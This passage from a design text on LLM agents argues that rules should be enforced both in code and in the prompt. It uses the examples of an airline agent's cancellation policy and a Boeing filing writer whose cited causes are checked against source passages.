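Many important rules need to be in both the code and the prompt. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) keeps the whole airline policy in the prompt and adds code for every requirement that software can enforce. The added code affects 6 of the 16 tools. The code stops a forbidden cancellation, and the prompt lets the agent explain the refusal and offer something else. If the rule were only in the code, the agent would not learn of it until the code rejected an action, and by then it might have promised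 the customer a cancellation.

The Boeing writer also needs both a prompt rule and a code check. Its prompt should forbid causes that the filing does not mention, since no simple condition in code can recognise an invented explanation. Code can require a passage from the filing for every stated cause and confirm that the passage exists. An entailment model or a person must still judge whether the passage supports the claim about supply chains.
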